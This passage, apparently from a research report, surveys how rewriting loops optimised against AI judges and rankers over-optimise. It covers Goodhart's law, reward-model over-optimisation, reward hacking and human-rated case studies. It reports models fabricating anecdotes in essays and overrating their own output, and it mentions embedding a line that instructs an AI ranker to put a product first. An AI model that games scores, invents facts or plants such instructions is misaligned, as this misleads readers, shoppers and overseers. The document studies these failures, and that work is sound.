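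The order of candidates adds error when the ranker reads a whole list at once. *Ranked by Position* (2026) moved one film through every position in a list of candidates and kept everything else fixed. For films with a relevance label of zero, the average rank the model gave differed by 3.09 places between the best and worst input positions. The difference was only 0.06 places for a second ranker designed to ignore order. In a similar test on musical instruments, *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 ranked the correct item noticeably better when it came first in the list than when it came tenth or twentieth.

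A three-place swing could be larger than the toaster's entire gain from the loop. If the program shuffles the ten listings before each scoring, the effect of order becomes noise and averages out. If it always puts the toaster seventh, the comparison between versions is fairer because the position helps or hurts them all equally, but the winning description may do less well in other positions.

A description's rank also depends on the competitors it is ranked against. A description that stresses a toaster's extra-wide slots might gain four places against nine toasters with narrow slots and none against nine with wide slots. Holding the rivals fixed, as Bagga and colleagues do, removes this source of variation. When a shopper asks a chatbot for recommendations without supplying a list, the rivals can change from run to run. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*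 (2026) calls the result a "generated set" and points out that a brand has to enter it before its position means anything.

### Sixty-two first places, replayed

*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) tested whether winning results could be repeated. It used 62 texts, each optimised in a loop until a model's recommendations put a chosen business first. The loop stopped at the first success, so each text's perfect record was based on a single answer. The researchers then tested each text in ten fresh sessions, with no memory of the optimisation and with the same source pages in the same order.

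| Model | Texts | First in all ten replays | Never first | Replays in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 | 33 | 0 | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23 | 4 | 2 | 58.3% |
| Both | 62 | 37 | 2 | 80.5% |

Most of the effect was real, since the chosen business never came first in 160 control sessions with the unedited pages. But texts that had succeeded in their only attempt went on to succeed about four times in five when replayed, and less than three times in five on Sonnet 5. In 26.1 per cent of the Sonnet 5 replays, the business did not appear in the ranked list at all.

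The gap between the models can't be attributed to the models alone, because Haiku ran with its randomness set to zero, Sonnet ran at its default settings, and the source pages were different. Even at zero, Haiku gave 16 different answers in 20 replays of one unedited set of pages, although the rank of the chosen business never changed. Caville and colleagues held the sources and their order fixed, so the test excludes the other kinds of noise described above. On a live search system, where both can change, a first-place ranking would probably recur less often.

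### Why a judge can do well overall and still choose badly

People often check an AI judge by correlating its scores with trusted ratings across a large and varied set of texts. A high correlation can be misleading when the judge has to choose between versions of one text. Landesberg (2026) tested this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt on a scale from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with reference scores supplied with the data.

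The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores came from the prompts, because some drew good answers from every model and others drew poor ones. Detecting these differences between prompts raised the judge's overall correlation, but it doesn't help choose between four answers to one prompt. The judge picked the best answer 31.6 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random choice, and captured 21.0 per cent of the improvement a perfect judge would have achieved over random choice.

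The normal model predicts roughly that figure. Choosing by a noisy score achieves a fraction $\sqrt{\lambda}$ of the gain from choosing perfectly, and $\sqrt{\lambda}$ equals the correlation between score and quality among the versions. With a correlation of 0.27, choosing by score should therefore achieve about 27 per cent of the possible gain. Landesberg's results for five other judges, tested on a shared sample of 500 prompts, fit this rule fairly well.

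| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Ties help explain why the GPT-5 judge fell short of 27 per cent. It used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67 per cent of the time. Landesberg gives the example of four answers with true values of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the choice is random and its expected value is about 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best answer. The toaster judge has the same problem if it gives a score of 8 to eight of the ten drafts.

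Scoring each answer five times and averaging broke many of the ties, but in a 500-prompt trial it improved the judge's accuracy by only three percentage points. When there were two answers to choose from, asking the judge to compare them directly instead of scoring them separately raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. But with four answers and every pair compared, direct comparison lowered the share from 26.2 to 12.3 per cent with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and from 79.8 to 68.6 per cent in a small pilot with GPT-5.

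Most of Landesberg's candidates came from different models or different instructions. Versions of one product description are likely to be more alike, and therefore harder to tell apart. A pilot with four answers from the same model is closer to that case. The judge captured only 2.2 per cent of the possible gain in that pilot, but the figure is very uncertain because it comes from 24 prompts.

Landesberg studied a single choice among existing answers. Nobody had written those answers to exploit the judge's mistakes, so the mistakes could be treated much like noise. In a rewriting loop, the editor uses the scores to write the next version, so it can learn which of the judge's mistakes raise the score.

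## Why pushing an imperfect score further can lower real quality

An editor that keeps finding the judge's mistakes can waste the shop's money and also make the text worse as its score rises, by replacing things that readers value with things that only the judge responds to. Goodhart's law, mentioned earlier, comes from Charles Goodhart's 1975 writing on British monetary policy, in which he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

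Extra rounds of rewriting are wasted if quality levels off and harmful if it falls, but neither his wording nor the looser modern one specifies which happens.

### Four mechanisms behind one law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together. The mildest is regressional Goodhart. When the shop selects descriptions by an imperfect score, it also selects for whatever else affects the score. The lucky winners described earlier are one case. Another is a lasting quirk in the ranker, such as slightly favouring the word "crisp", so that the top description wins partly because it contains that word. If the score's errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, the shrinkage formula applies and quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly. This mechanism can make gains disappointing, and can look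 like a plateau when the versions hardly differ, but it doesn't predict a decline.

Extremal Goodhart can explain why pushing a score further lowers real quality. Among ordinary listings, longer descriptions may be more helpful, and a ranker trained on such listings may treat length as a sign of quality. The loop then produces a 900-word description of a toaster, which few shoppers will finish. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of extremal Goodhart. In one, the ranker's rule was an approximation that worked only for ordinary listings. In the other, the real relationship changes at some point, for instance because the marketplace hides everything after the first 300 words behind a link. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to estimating within the range of known data, and extremal Goodhart to estimating beyond it. Statistics can correct for regressional Goodhart,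 but extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden.

In causal Goodhart, an edit copies a sign of quality without its cause. Suppose careful sellers measure their products and also write clear descriptions, so exact measurements tend to appear in good listings. The editor then gives the depth of a toaster's crumb tray to the nearest tenth of a millimetre. The score rises, but shoppers learn nothing useful. On its own, this mechanism predicts that real quality will level off, although enough useless measurements will eventually bury the useful ones. In the most direct version, the editor sets the score itself, for example by adding a line to the description that instructs any AI system to rank this toaster first.

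Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with different goals. For the marketplace, that party is the toaster shop, which wants to come first, while the marketplace wants a ranking that helps shoppers. If the marketplace announces that it will favour descriptions that answer common questions, sellers may add a list of questions and answer them all vaguely. Manheim and Garrabrant relate such cases to the story of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, and so gave people a reason to breed them. Real quality follows no standard curve as the score rises, because the other party can cause any of the previous effects. Quality seems likely to fall if that party searches hard for the ranker's worst flaws.

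### Measuring the decline with a stand-in for people

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Their models date from the GPT-3 era, but later research still builds on their curves. They studied reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. To see quality peak and fall, they had to measure it reliably at every stage, and human ratings on that scale would have cost too much.

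The researchers therefore used a model in place of people. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. A proxy corresponds to the shop's ranker. The researchers optimised answers against the proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

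The researchers optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a writing model produced $n$ answers to the same prompt, and the researchers kept the one the proxy scored highest. In reinforcement learning, they repeatedly adjusted the writing model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

To measure how far each method had moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting model writes text $x$ with probability $Q(x)$ and the optimised one writes it with probability $P(x)$, then

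$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where the logarithm is the natural one. The result is zero if the two models write every text equally often, and it grows as the optimised model favours texts that the starting model rarely wrote. Suppose the starting model stuffs 10 per cent of its toaster descriptions with keywords. If optimisation raises that share to 50 per cent and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is $0.5\log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.9)$, or about 0.51. At 90 per cent it would be 1.76.

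Best-of-n sampling leaves the writing model alone, but it still changes which texts come out. Gao and colleagues calculate its KL divergence as

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula gives an upper limit, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes. A model that can write only two descriptions, each half the time, can't get further than $\log 2$, or 0.69, however many samples the shop draws. For long texts with many possible wordings, the formula should be close.

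With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the average gain $R$ in gold score:

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \quad \text{for best-of-}n, \qquad R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) \quad \text{for reinforcement learning.}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The researchers fitted both to data separately for each method.

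### Where the peak falls

For best-of-n, suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ as illustrative values. The slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 2$, where it equals $2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1$. A distance of 2 means a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 147 samples. The gain falls back to zero at $d = 4$, which takes about 24 million samples.

| Samples | Distance $d$ | Gain in gold score |
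|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 1.50 | 0.94 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.94 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The first six samples give about three-quarters of the achievable gain, and any number from 25 to 1,400 gives a gain within 6 or 7 per cent of the peak. With these coefficients, someone using best-of-n would have to take far more samples than the optimum to do much harm.

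The bottom row is an extrapolation to millions of samples, more than the experiment drew. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000, where $d$ is about 3.2, and the prediction held.

With the same coefficients, the reinforcement learning curve would peak at $d = e^3$, or about 20. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same rise in score, so the later peak doesn't mean it is ten times safer. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare different methods. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. The logarithmic curve also can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

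Over-optimisation depends heavily on the quality of the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. In the example, halving $\beta$ to 0.125 doubles the peak gain and moves the peak from $d = 2$ to $d = 4$, or from 147 samples to 24 million.

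The size of the writing model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started with better answers. Both reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence. Those were the only two sizes tested, so this is weak evidence about what a stronger editor would do in a rewriting loop.

Gao and colleagues think $\alpha$ falls short of the rise in the proxy's own score because of regressional Goodhart. They think extremal Goodhart is mostly responsible for $\beta$, and so for the decline in real quality. They didn't expect their models to be capable of adversarial manipulation, and warn that the curves may not hold for models that are.

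### When large errors are common enough to erase the gain

A fitted curve describes a decline in quality without explaining it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask what kind of error in the score could cause such a decline. They treat the score as true quality plus an error, and consider what happens to average quality when someone accepts only texts above a very high score. Whether average quality improves depends largely on how common huge errors are.

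An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of its exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as $x$ grows:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(\text{error} > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

Financial returns are a familiar example of a heavy-tailed distribution, since a single day can bring an enormous gain or loss. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, so very large ones are extremely rare.

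Suppose a toaster description gets an extremely high score. If the score's error is light-tailed and unrelated to quality, the most likely explanation is a very good description with a fairly large error in its favour, because that combination is more probable than one enormous error. If the error is heavy-tailed, the most likely explanation is one enormous error on an ordinary description. As the shop raises the score it requires, such mistakes make up more of what it accepts, and average quality falls back to where it was before any selection. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart and prove it for independent errors whose tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, average quality keeps rising, without limit if quality itself has none.

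An invented example shows how the gain disappears. True quality averages 7.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the judge's ordinary noise has the same standard deviation, and the scale has no upper limit. One description in 10,000 contains wording that adds 4 points to its score. Among descriptions that score above 9, only about 4 per cent contain the wording, and average quality is about 8.1. Among those that score above 10, about 89 per cent contain it, and average quality is only 7.2. A heavy tail has ever larger and rarer scoring errors, so raising the threshold only selects for larger errors. This example doesn't strictly have a heavy tail, because its single error has a fixed size and a high enough threshold would start to favour better descriptions again.

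Developers often limit KL divergence from the original model during training to try to keep a model from producing texts that the judge scores wrongly. Kwa and colleagues prove that this gives no guarantee when the judge's error is heavy-tailed. A model could write a vastly overrated text once in a great many attempts and otherwise behave exactly as before. Its average score would be high, but its KL divergence would be tiny and its real quality would be almost unchanged.

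Reward models' errors may be light-tailed in practice, meaning that large errors are very rare. Kwa and colleagues had a chat model write 16,000 short texts, and the scores from a reward model with 7 billion parameters were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings that the reward model would score highly. A model that produced the best string they found 1 per cent of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of more than 13 from the original model. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of all possible strings, and a roughly normal distribution of scores suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove them.

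If errors are light-tailed, though, something else must explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality, so that the texts the judge overrates most are also worse. For example, a paragraph that repeats likely search terms raises the ranker's score but pushes the slot width further down the page. Kwa and colleagues also note that the reward models Gao and colleagues used may have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the ones they tested themselves.

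Even a judge whose scores are right on average at every level of quality can lead to worse texts being chosen. In one example, the judge scores very good and very bad texts exactly but is erratic about middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling texts that it greatly overrates. The proof that the top-scoring version is still a good choice when scores are noisy assumes that the noise is much the same for every version.

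In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless for the real goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which one applies again depends on the tail, here that of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal.

Many AI judges in rewriting loops score texts out of ten, and a capped score can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The cap limits how much one overrated text can raise an average. It helps less when the loop returns only one text, because an overrated text can still get the top score.

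### What later work confirmed and revised

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when $n$ is large and the reward model is imperfect. It then selects answers that score well because of the reward model's errors. They also found that best-of-n can perform as well as possible with an ideal $n$ and a starting model that is likely enough to write good answers.

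*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible ways for real quality to change as optimisation increases: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. When quality rises and then falls, the paper calls the last point before the decline the hacking threshold. Quality may never decline if the judge is good enough, but it falls from the first step if the judge scores worse texts higher.

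They also claim that, for best-of-n and similar methods, real quality can change direction at most once, whatever the true reward looks like. That seems too strong. Suppose a description is good only if its score falls between the 80th and 97th percentiles or in the top 0.01 per cent. The best of 10 samples is then good about 63 per cent of the time, the best of 200 about 2 per cent, and the best of 100,000 almost always, so quality rises, falls and rises again. Judges that score this way may be rare, but one observed decline doesn't prove that every later version will be worse.

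The exact formula is also less certain than the general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the work to methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and measures quality by GPT-4's verdicts. The reinforcement learning curve fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well.

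The clearest revision concerns the judge. Gao and colleagues found that more training data helped but couldn't give a tidy rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a proxy learns from $M$ comparisons and the optimiser can move by a KL divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}.$$

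Increasing $K$ beyond roughly $\log M$ brings no further gain in quality, because the proxy doesn't contain enough information to guide further changes. If the proxy used its data ideally, quality would then plateau. Quality falls only if the proxy uses its data less well, for example by giving confident scores to texts unlike any it has learned from.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For their smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99 per cent of the variation in peak gain, although $\log M$ fit almost as well. When they added noise that reversed a third of the labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained about 95 per cent. Improvement is slow under either formula, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40 per cent.

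Their target was still a model, as it was for Gao and colleagues, who point out that this design does not capture differences between the gold model's labels and what people want. With real readers, quality could peak earlier than these experiments suggest.

There is also evidence that a model's distance from its starting point doesn't alone determine where real quality peaks. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports results for one training method on language models of three sizes. At similar KL divergences (a measure of that distance), the middle-sized model over-optimised severely, while the smaller and larger ones showed no immediate collapse.

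### From samples and training steps to rounds

None of these experiments has an editor revise one text round by round. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares three ways of optimising a score: training a model, selecting among samples and changing prompts. It finds that they fail in similar ways, but that the evidence doesn't support "a single universal law".

The basic mechanism carries over to loops that only edit text. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an optimiser that learned to copy the wording an AI judge favoured. The record of earlier edits contained no sign that the judge was sensitive to keywords, but the optimiser still came across this sensitivity because copying the wording raised the score more easily than being precise did.

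The numbers carry over much less well to a rewriting loop. Best-of-n draws every sample from the same starting model, so even a hundred samples stay close to what that model would normally write. In a rewriting loop, each edit starts from the previous version. This is more like reinforcement learning, where each step changes the model produced by the step before. In the reinforcement learning experiments by Gao and colleagues, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

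If a round did count as one sample, the gain in the example above would be 0.83 after ten rounds and still rising, and the peak would be more than a hundred rounds away. The ten-round experiment on web articles, whose scores flattened after about five rounds, would be far too short to show over-optimisation. If each round moves further than a sample does, five rounds could be enough. The theory doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

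Measuring how far a loop has moved from the starting model would help, but in practice no one measures this with KL divergence. KL divergence compares two probability distributions, and the shop gets only one description from the loop. To estimate it, the shop would have to run the whole loop many times and work out how likely the starting model was to write each result.

*Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) tracks the similarity between versions of a text over ten successive revisions, though it doesn't describe any ranker guiding the edits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet inserted a lot of text and drifted from the original meaning, while GPT-4o edited more conservatively. Ten rounds with one model may therefore change a text much more than ten rounds with another.

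Similarity can mislead too, for a reason that Gao and colleagues give about KL divergence. A large change may have nothing to do with the score, while a small, well-aimed one may affect it greatly. The editor could paraphrase every sentence about the toaster without changing its ranking, yet adding one line addressed to the AI system might move the toaster to first place.

The rewriting loop also doesn't train the editor, whereas reinforcement learning can push a model into writing text that it would hardly ever have produced before. Without that training, the editor will probably go on writing fluent product copy, which may keep it away from the strangest texts that the ranker overrates. But it can often read the ranker's reasons as well as its score, so it might find a weakness in fewer attempts.

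The ranker also stays the same. Developers training a model can update the reward model with fresh human feedback. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeated updates reduced over-optimisation, although the improvement began to level off after three. The toaster shop can't retrain the marketplace's ranker, so a flaw the editor finds in round two is still there in round ten.

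The theory's main prediction for rewriting loops is therefore that quality should rise, peak and then fall if the ranker makes its biggest errors on worse descriptions. A better ranker should move the peak further out. To estimate how many rounds it takes to reach the peak, the shop would also need to know how far its loop moves each round. The table uses the best-of-n curve with $\alpha = 1$ and assumes, for illustration, that $d$ grows by the same amount every round.

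| Distance moved per round | Peak with $\beta = 0.25$ | Peak with a better judge, $\beta = 0.125$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Round 20 | Round 40 |
| 0.4 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
| 1.0 | Round 2 | Round 4 |

The theory allows every entry in the table, and the ranker's own scores can't show which one applies.

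## Rewriting loops checked by human readers

Pan and colleagues had people grade every version of the college application essays to see whether readers agreed with the AI judge. Their experiment is still the clearest case of an AI judge and human readers increasingly disagreeing during a rewriting loop.

### Five rounds on college essays

The experiment began with 23 essays collected in 2019, before students were likely to have help from a language model. One copy of a model marked each essay out of ten, overall and on four items: conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. A second copy rewrote the essays. Each run lasted five rounds.

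The researchers varied how much of the earlier exchange each copy could see. The author and the judge each saw either one previous round or three, which makes four settings. With 23 essays in each setting, a full set was 92 runs. They did one set with GPT-3.5 and another with GPT-4, two models from 2023 that OpenAI has long since replaced.

The researchers hired 23 freelance graders, all native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. Three of them graded each version. No grader saw two versions from the same run, so none could give an essay a higher grade for looking more polished than the previous draft.

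With GPT-3.5, the judge and the readers gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose well above the readers' and stayed high, while the readers' marks fell in the last round. Conventions was the only item on which both sets of marks kept rising. On the other three, the readers' marks either levelled off after one round or fell towards the end.

The gap was smaller with GPT-4. Its marks were higher than the readers' in the middle rounds, but the readers' marks were rising again by the end. An early stall in the readers' marks therefore didn't mean the remaining rounds were useless.

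### The judge that saw no history

Pan and colleagues also had another copy of the judge mark each version without access to earlier drafts or comments. They did not show its marks to the author. With GPT-3.5, this copy's marks stayed close to the human readers' marks.

The scores were inflated because GPT-3.5 judged the essays inside the conversation. If it were simply a poor judge of essays or biased towards machine-written prose, it should also have overrated the late versions when it judged them alone, and it did not. In the earlier notation, the ranker's lasting error $b_t$ depended on what was already in the judge's context as well as on the text being judged.

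The gap appeared when author and judge saw the same number of past rounds, and it was wider when both saw three than when both saw one. It was not statistically significant when one saw three and the other saw one, so giving the judge more history wasn't enough to cause the problem. But each setting had only 23 essays, so a moderate gap could have gone undetected.

Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies of the model to misread the rubric in the same way. They also suggest that two copies of one model miss the same flaws, so the edits drift towards essays that both overrate. The second idea is hard to accept as a full explanation, because in their own results the no-history judge was also a copy of the same model and overrated the essays less.

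A marketplace ranker normally doesn't retain last week's description of the toaster, so this kind of inflation shouldn't arise there. It could easily arise if the shop uses a stand-in judge and keeps it in one long conversation with the editor. Opening a new session for each scoring would be a simple precaution, but it wouldn't fix flaws that the ranker shows on a first reading.

### What the editor changed

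Pan and colleagues print a sample run for each model. In the GPT-3.5 run, the original text is a student's account of how most of a school choral-speaking team failed to turn up for practice, and it ends with a joke about the team's later success. In response to the judge model's feedback that the text needed deeper reflection, the author model added sentences about leadership and trust. By the fourth rewrite, the joke was gone, the ending described "a more empathetic and inclusive approach", and the judge's mark for depth had risen from 6 to 9.

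In the same run, the third rewrite happened to be identical to the second, yet the judge lowered its mark for details from 9 to 7. Either the longer history or randomness must have caused the change.

The GPT-4 run is more worrying. The original essay gave general advice about happiness. After the judge's feedback called for personal anecdotes, the author model added a difficult semester at college and, a round later, a best friend called Lisa who works as a lawyer. Neither was in the original. The judge's mark for depth rose from 7 to 9 after the first addition.

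An applicant who submitted that essay would be making up a life story, but a grader who read only one version couldn't tell. Some of the later rise in readers' marks for GPT-4 may therefore come from convincing inventions.

### Loops in which the model grades itself

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied loops in which a model scores its own output and accepts a revision only if the score goes up. In one test, models translated sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English and revised them for up to ten rounds. GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own translations higher and higher scores, but an automatic measure that compares translations with a human reference showed no matching improvement.

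For each model, a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations from before the first round and 50 from after the tenth on a scale from −25 to 0.

| Model | Overrated its translations at the start by | Overrated them after ten rounds by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 points | 14.6 points |
| Gemini | 9.6 points | 17.6 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 points | 21.9 points |

The student found no measurable improvement in any of the three. One rater is thin evidence, but the automatic measure gave the same answer.

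One sentence in the test is about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4's first translation said that healthy rats developed diabetes, and the human score was −11. Over two revisions, GPT-4 changed "at this point" to "presently" and tidied the rest of the wording, but kept the error. The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave its translation 0, a perfect score.

Part of this inflation is probably the optimiser's curse, because a loop that accepts only rewrites with higher scores will accept some that scored higher by chance. Xu and colleagues saw similar inflation without any rewriting. When a small Llama model picked the best of its own samples, the overrating grew from 8.75 points with one sample to 20.9 with 32. They attribute this to a model's bias towards its own output, but a noisy but unbiased judge would also produce some of the increase.

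When the researchers replaced the self-scores with feedback from a model that could see the reference translation, the translations improved over five rounds, so the loop itself wasn't the problem. The feedback identified where the errors were and how serious they were, but didn't supply corrections. Few real loops can use this kind of feedback, because people who already have a reference translation don't need a new one.

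A loop can also do damage that its score was never meant to measure. A different team, Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues (2024), ran a loop that rewrote tweets to increase engagement, and they report that the tweets also became more toxic. Simulated people supplied the ratings, so this was not a check by human readers. Unlike in the essay case, the tweets could get worse even if the engagement score were accurate. The toaster shop might likewise win real clicks with a description that promises too much, and then pay for the returns.

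### Ten rounds of advice for rice growers

In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had experts rate a text through ten rounds of revision. The data came from 28 rice fields on a single farm in Fukushima, Japan. A statistical model predicted the yields, and a chart showed which factors influenced its predictions most. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, turned the chart into advice for farmers. In each round, it proposed further analyses, wrote the code for them, and used the results to rewrite the advice.

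Twelve crop scientists, all with PhDs, rated the original advice and the ten revisions. They read the texts in random order without knowing which round each came from, and scored them from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including clarity, practicality and scientific credibility. Fourteen AI judges from five companies did the same.

| Raters | Round 0 | Best round | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
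| AI judges | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

The crop scientists' average fell by about 2.3 points after round 3 and finished a full point below the original advice.

The early rounds improved the advice by making it more specific. The original told farmers to "maintain shallow flooding during hot periods". By round 3, the advice gave water depths in centimetres and included instructions for when the daily maximum stayed below 22°C for more than five days. Later rounds kept adding material. By round 10, Claude had generated 93 figures, and the analyses included simulations of financial risk. The experts' rating for conciseness fell from a high of 4.83 to 2.33. In round 9, the analysis turned to whether the added complexity was helping farmers.

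Ratings for cost consideration moved the other way. The experts gave their highest marks for it, 4.67, in rounds 7 and 8, and the AI judges gave theirs in round 9. But the data contained no prices or costs, so Claude had no evidence for its economic advice. The criterion was whether the advice addressed costs, and even specialists gave credit for unsupported advice.

This decline is much closer to the effect of forced edits, which probably explain the ten-round curve for web articles. Claude's instructions asked for new figures and a new version every round, whether or not the advice needed them. Claude never saw a rating, so it had no score to exploit, and the decline should not be called over-optimisation. The AI judges also found a decline, though a milder one. The result adds evidence from human readers that forced edits can leave a text worse than the original.

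These models seem to have a general tendency to add things. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents*, the models tended to suggest elaborations, while human editors often deleted and simplified. The paper also mentions an older revision system in which people accepted most of the suggestions in early rounds and fewer in later ones.

The exact position of the peak is uncertain. The twelve experts' ratings are fairly reliable for these texts, but the texts all come from one run of one model on one farm's data. Another run might have peaked at round 1 or round 6. A smooth curve fitted to the experts' average ratings peaks at 4.52 at round 2.5, so the 4.91 for round 3 may be partly luck.

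### Whether AI judges could find the peak

The AI judges scored the text too high on every criterion, by 1.4 to 2.3 points on average. An AI rating of 6 is therefore a poor guide to what an expert would think. The judges were better at ranking the versions, which is all that choosing one requires.

Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the rounds at which AI and expert scores peaked on eight series, one for each criterion and one for the overall average. The AI panel's average peaked within one round of the experts' average on all eight. Among individual judges, Gemini 3.0 Pro came within one round on seven series, while Claude Sonnet 4, the model that had written the advice, did worst, with only one. A round chosen at random would be that close on roughly three series in ten.

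The researchers link Claude's poor result to the tendency of models to favour their own output. That is plausible and fits the self-grading results, but this experiment had only one author model, so Claude Sonnet 4 might have been just as bad at judging advice from another model.

The 87.5 per cent figure also needs caution. Gemini was the best of fourteen judges on a small test, so the optimiser's curse applies to the choice of judge as well as the choice of text. The eight series also overlap, because they all describe the same texts and one is the average of the other seven. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest first testing judges against experts, then letting a panel of the good ones decide when to stop rewriting, but they describe this as guidance from a single case that still needs validation.

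### Few loops with recent models have human ratings

Few rewriting loops that use models from 2025 or 2026 have been rated by people. The rice experiment appears to be the only one with a human rating for every round, and no score guided its edits. In the essay design, a judge steers the edits and people grade each version. No published experiment seems to have repeated that design with a current model.

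The largest recent check, *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compares only the text before and after refinement. Four models translated literary texts and then revised their own translations. Professional translators assessed the results in seven language pairs, covering more than a million translated words. The table shows how the scores changed when the instruction simply asked for a better translation.

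| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |

Refinement helped all four models overall, so repeated rewriting doesn't inevitably spoil a text. But accuracy fell slightly for three of them. The essay graders saw lasting improvement only in grammar and punctuation, and Xu and colleagues found that translations became more fluent but no more correct. Models seem to improve wording more reliably than content.

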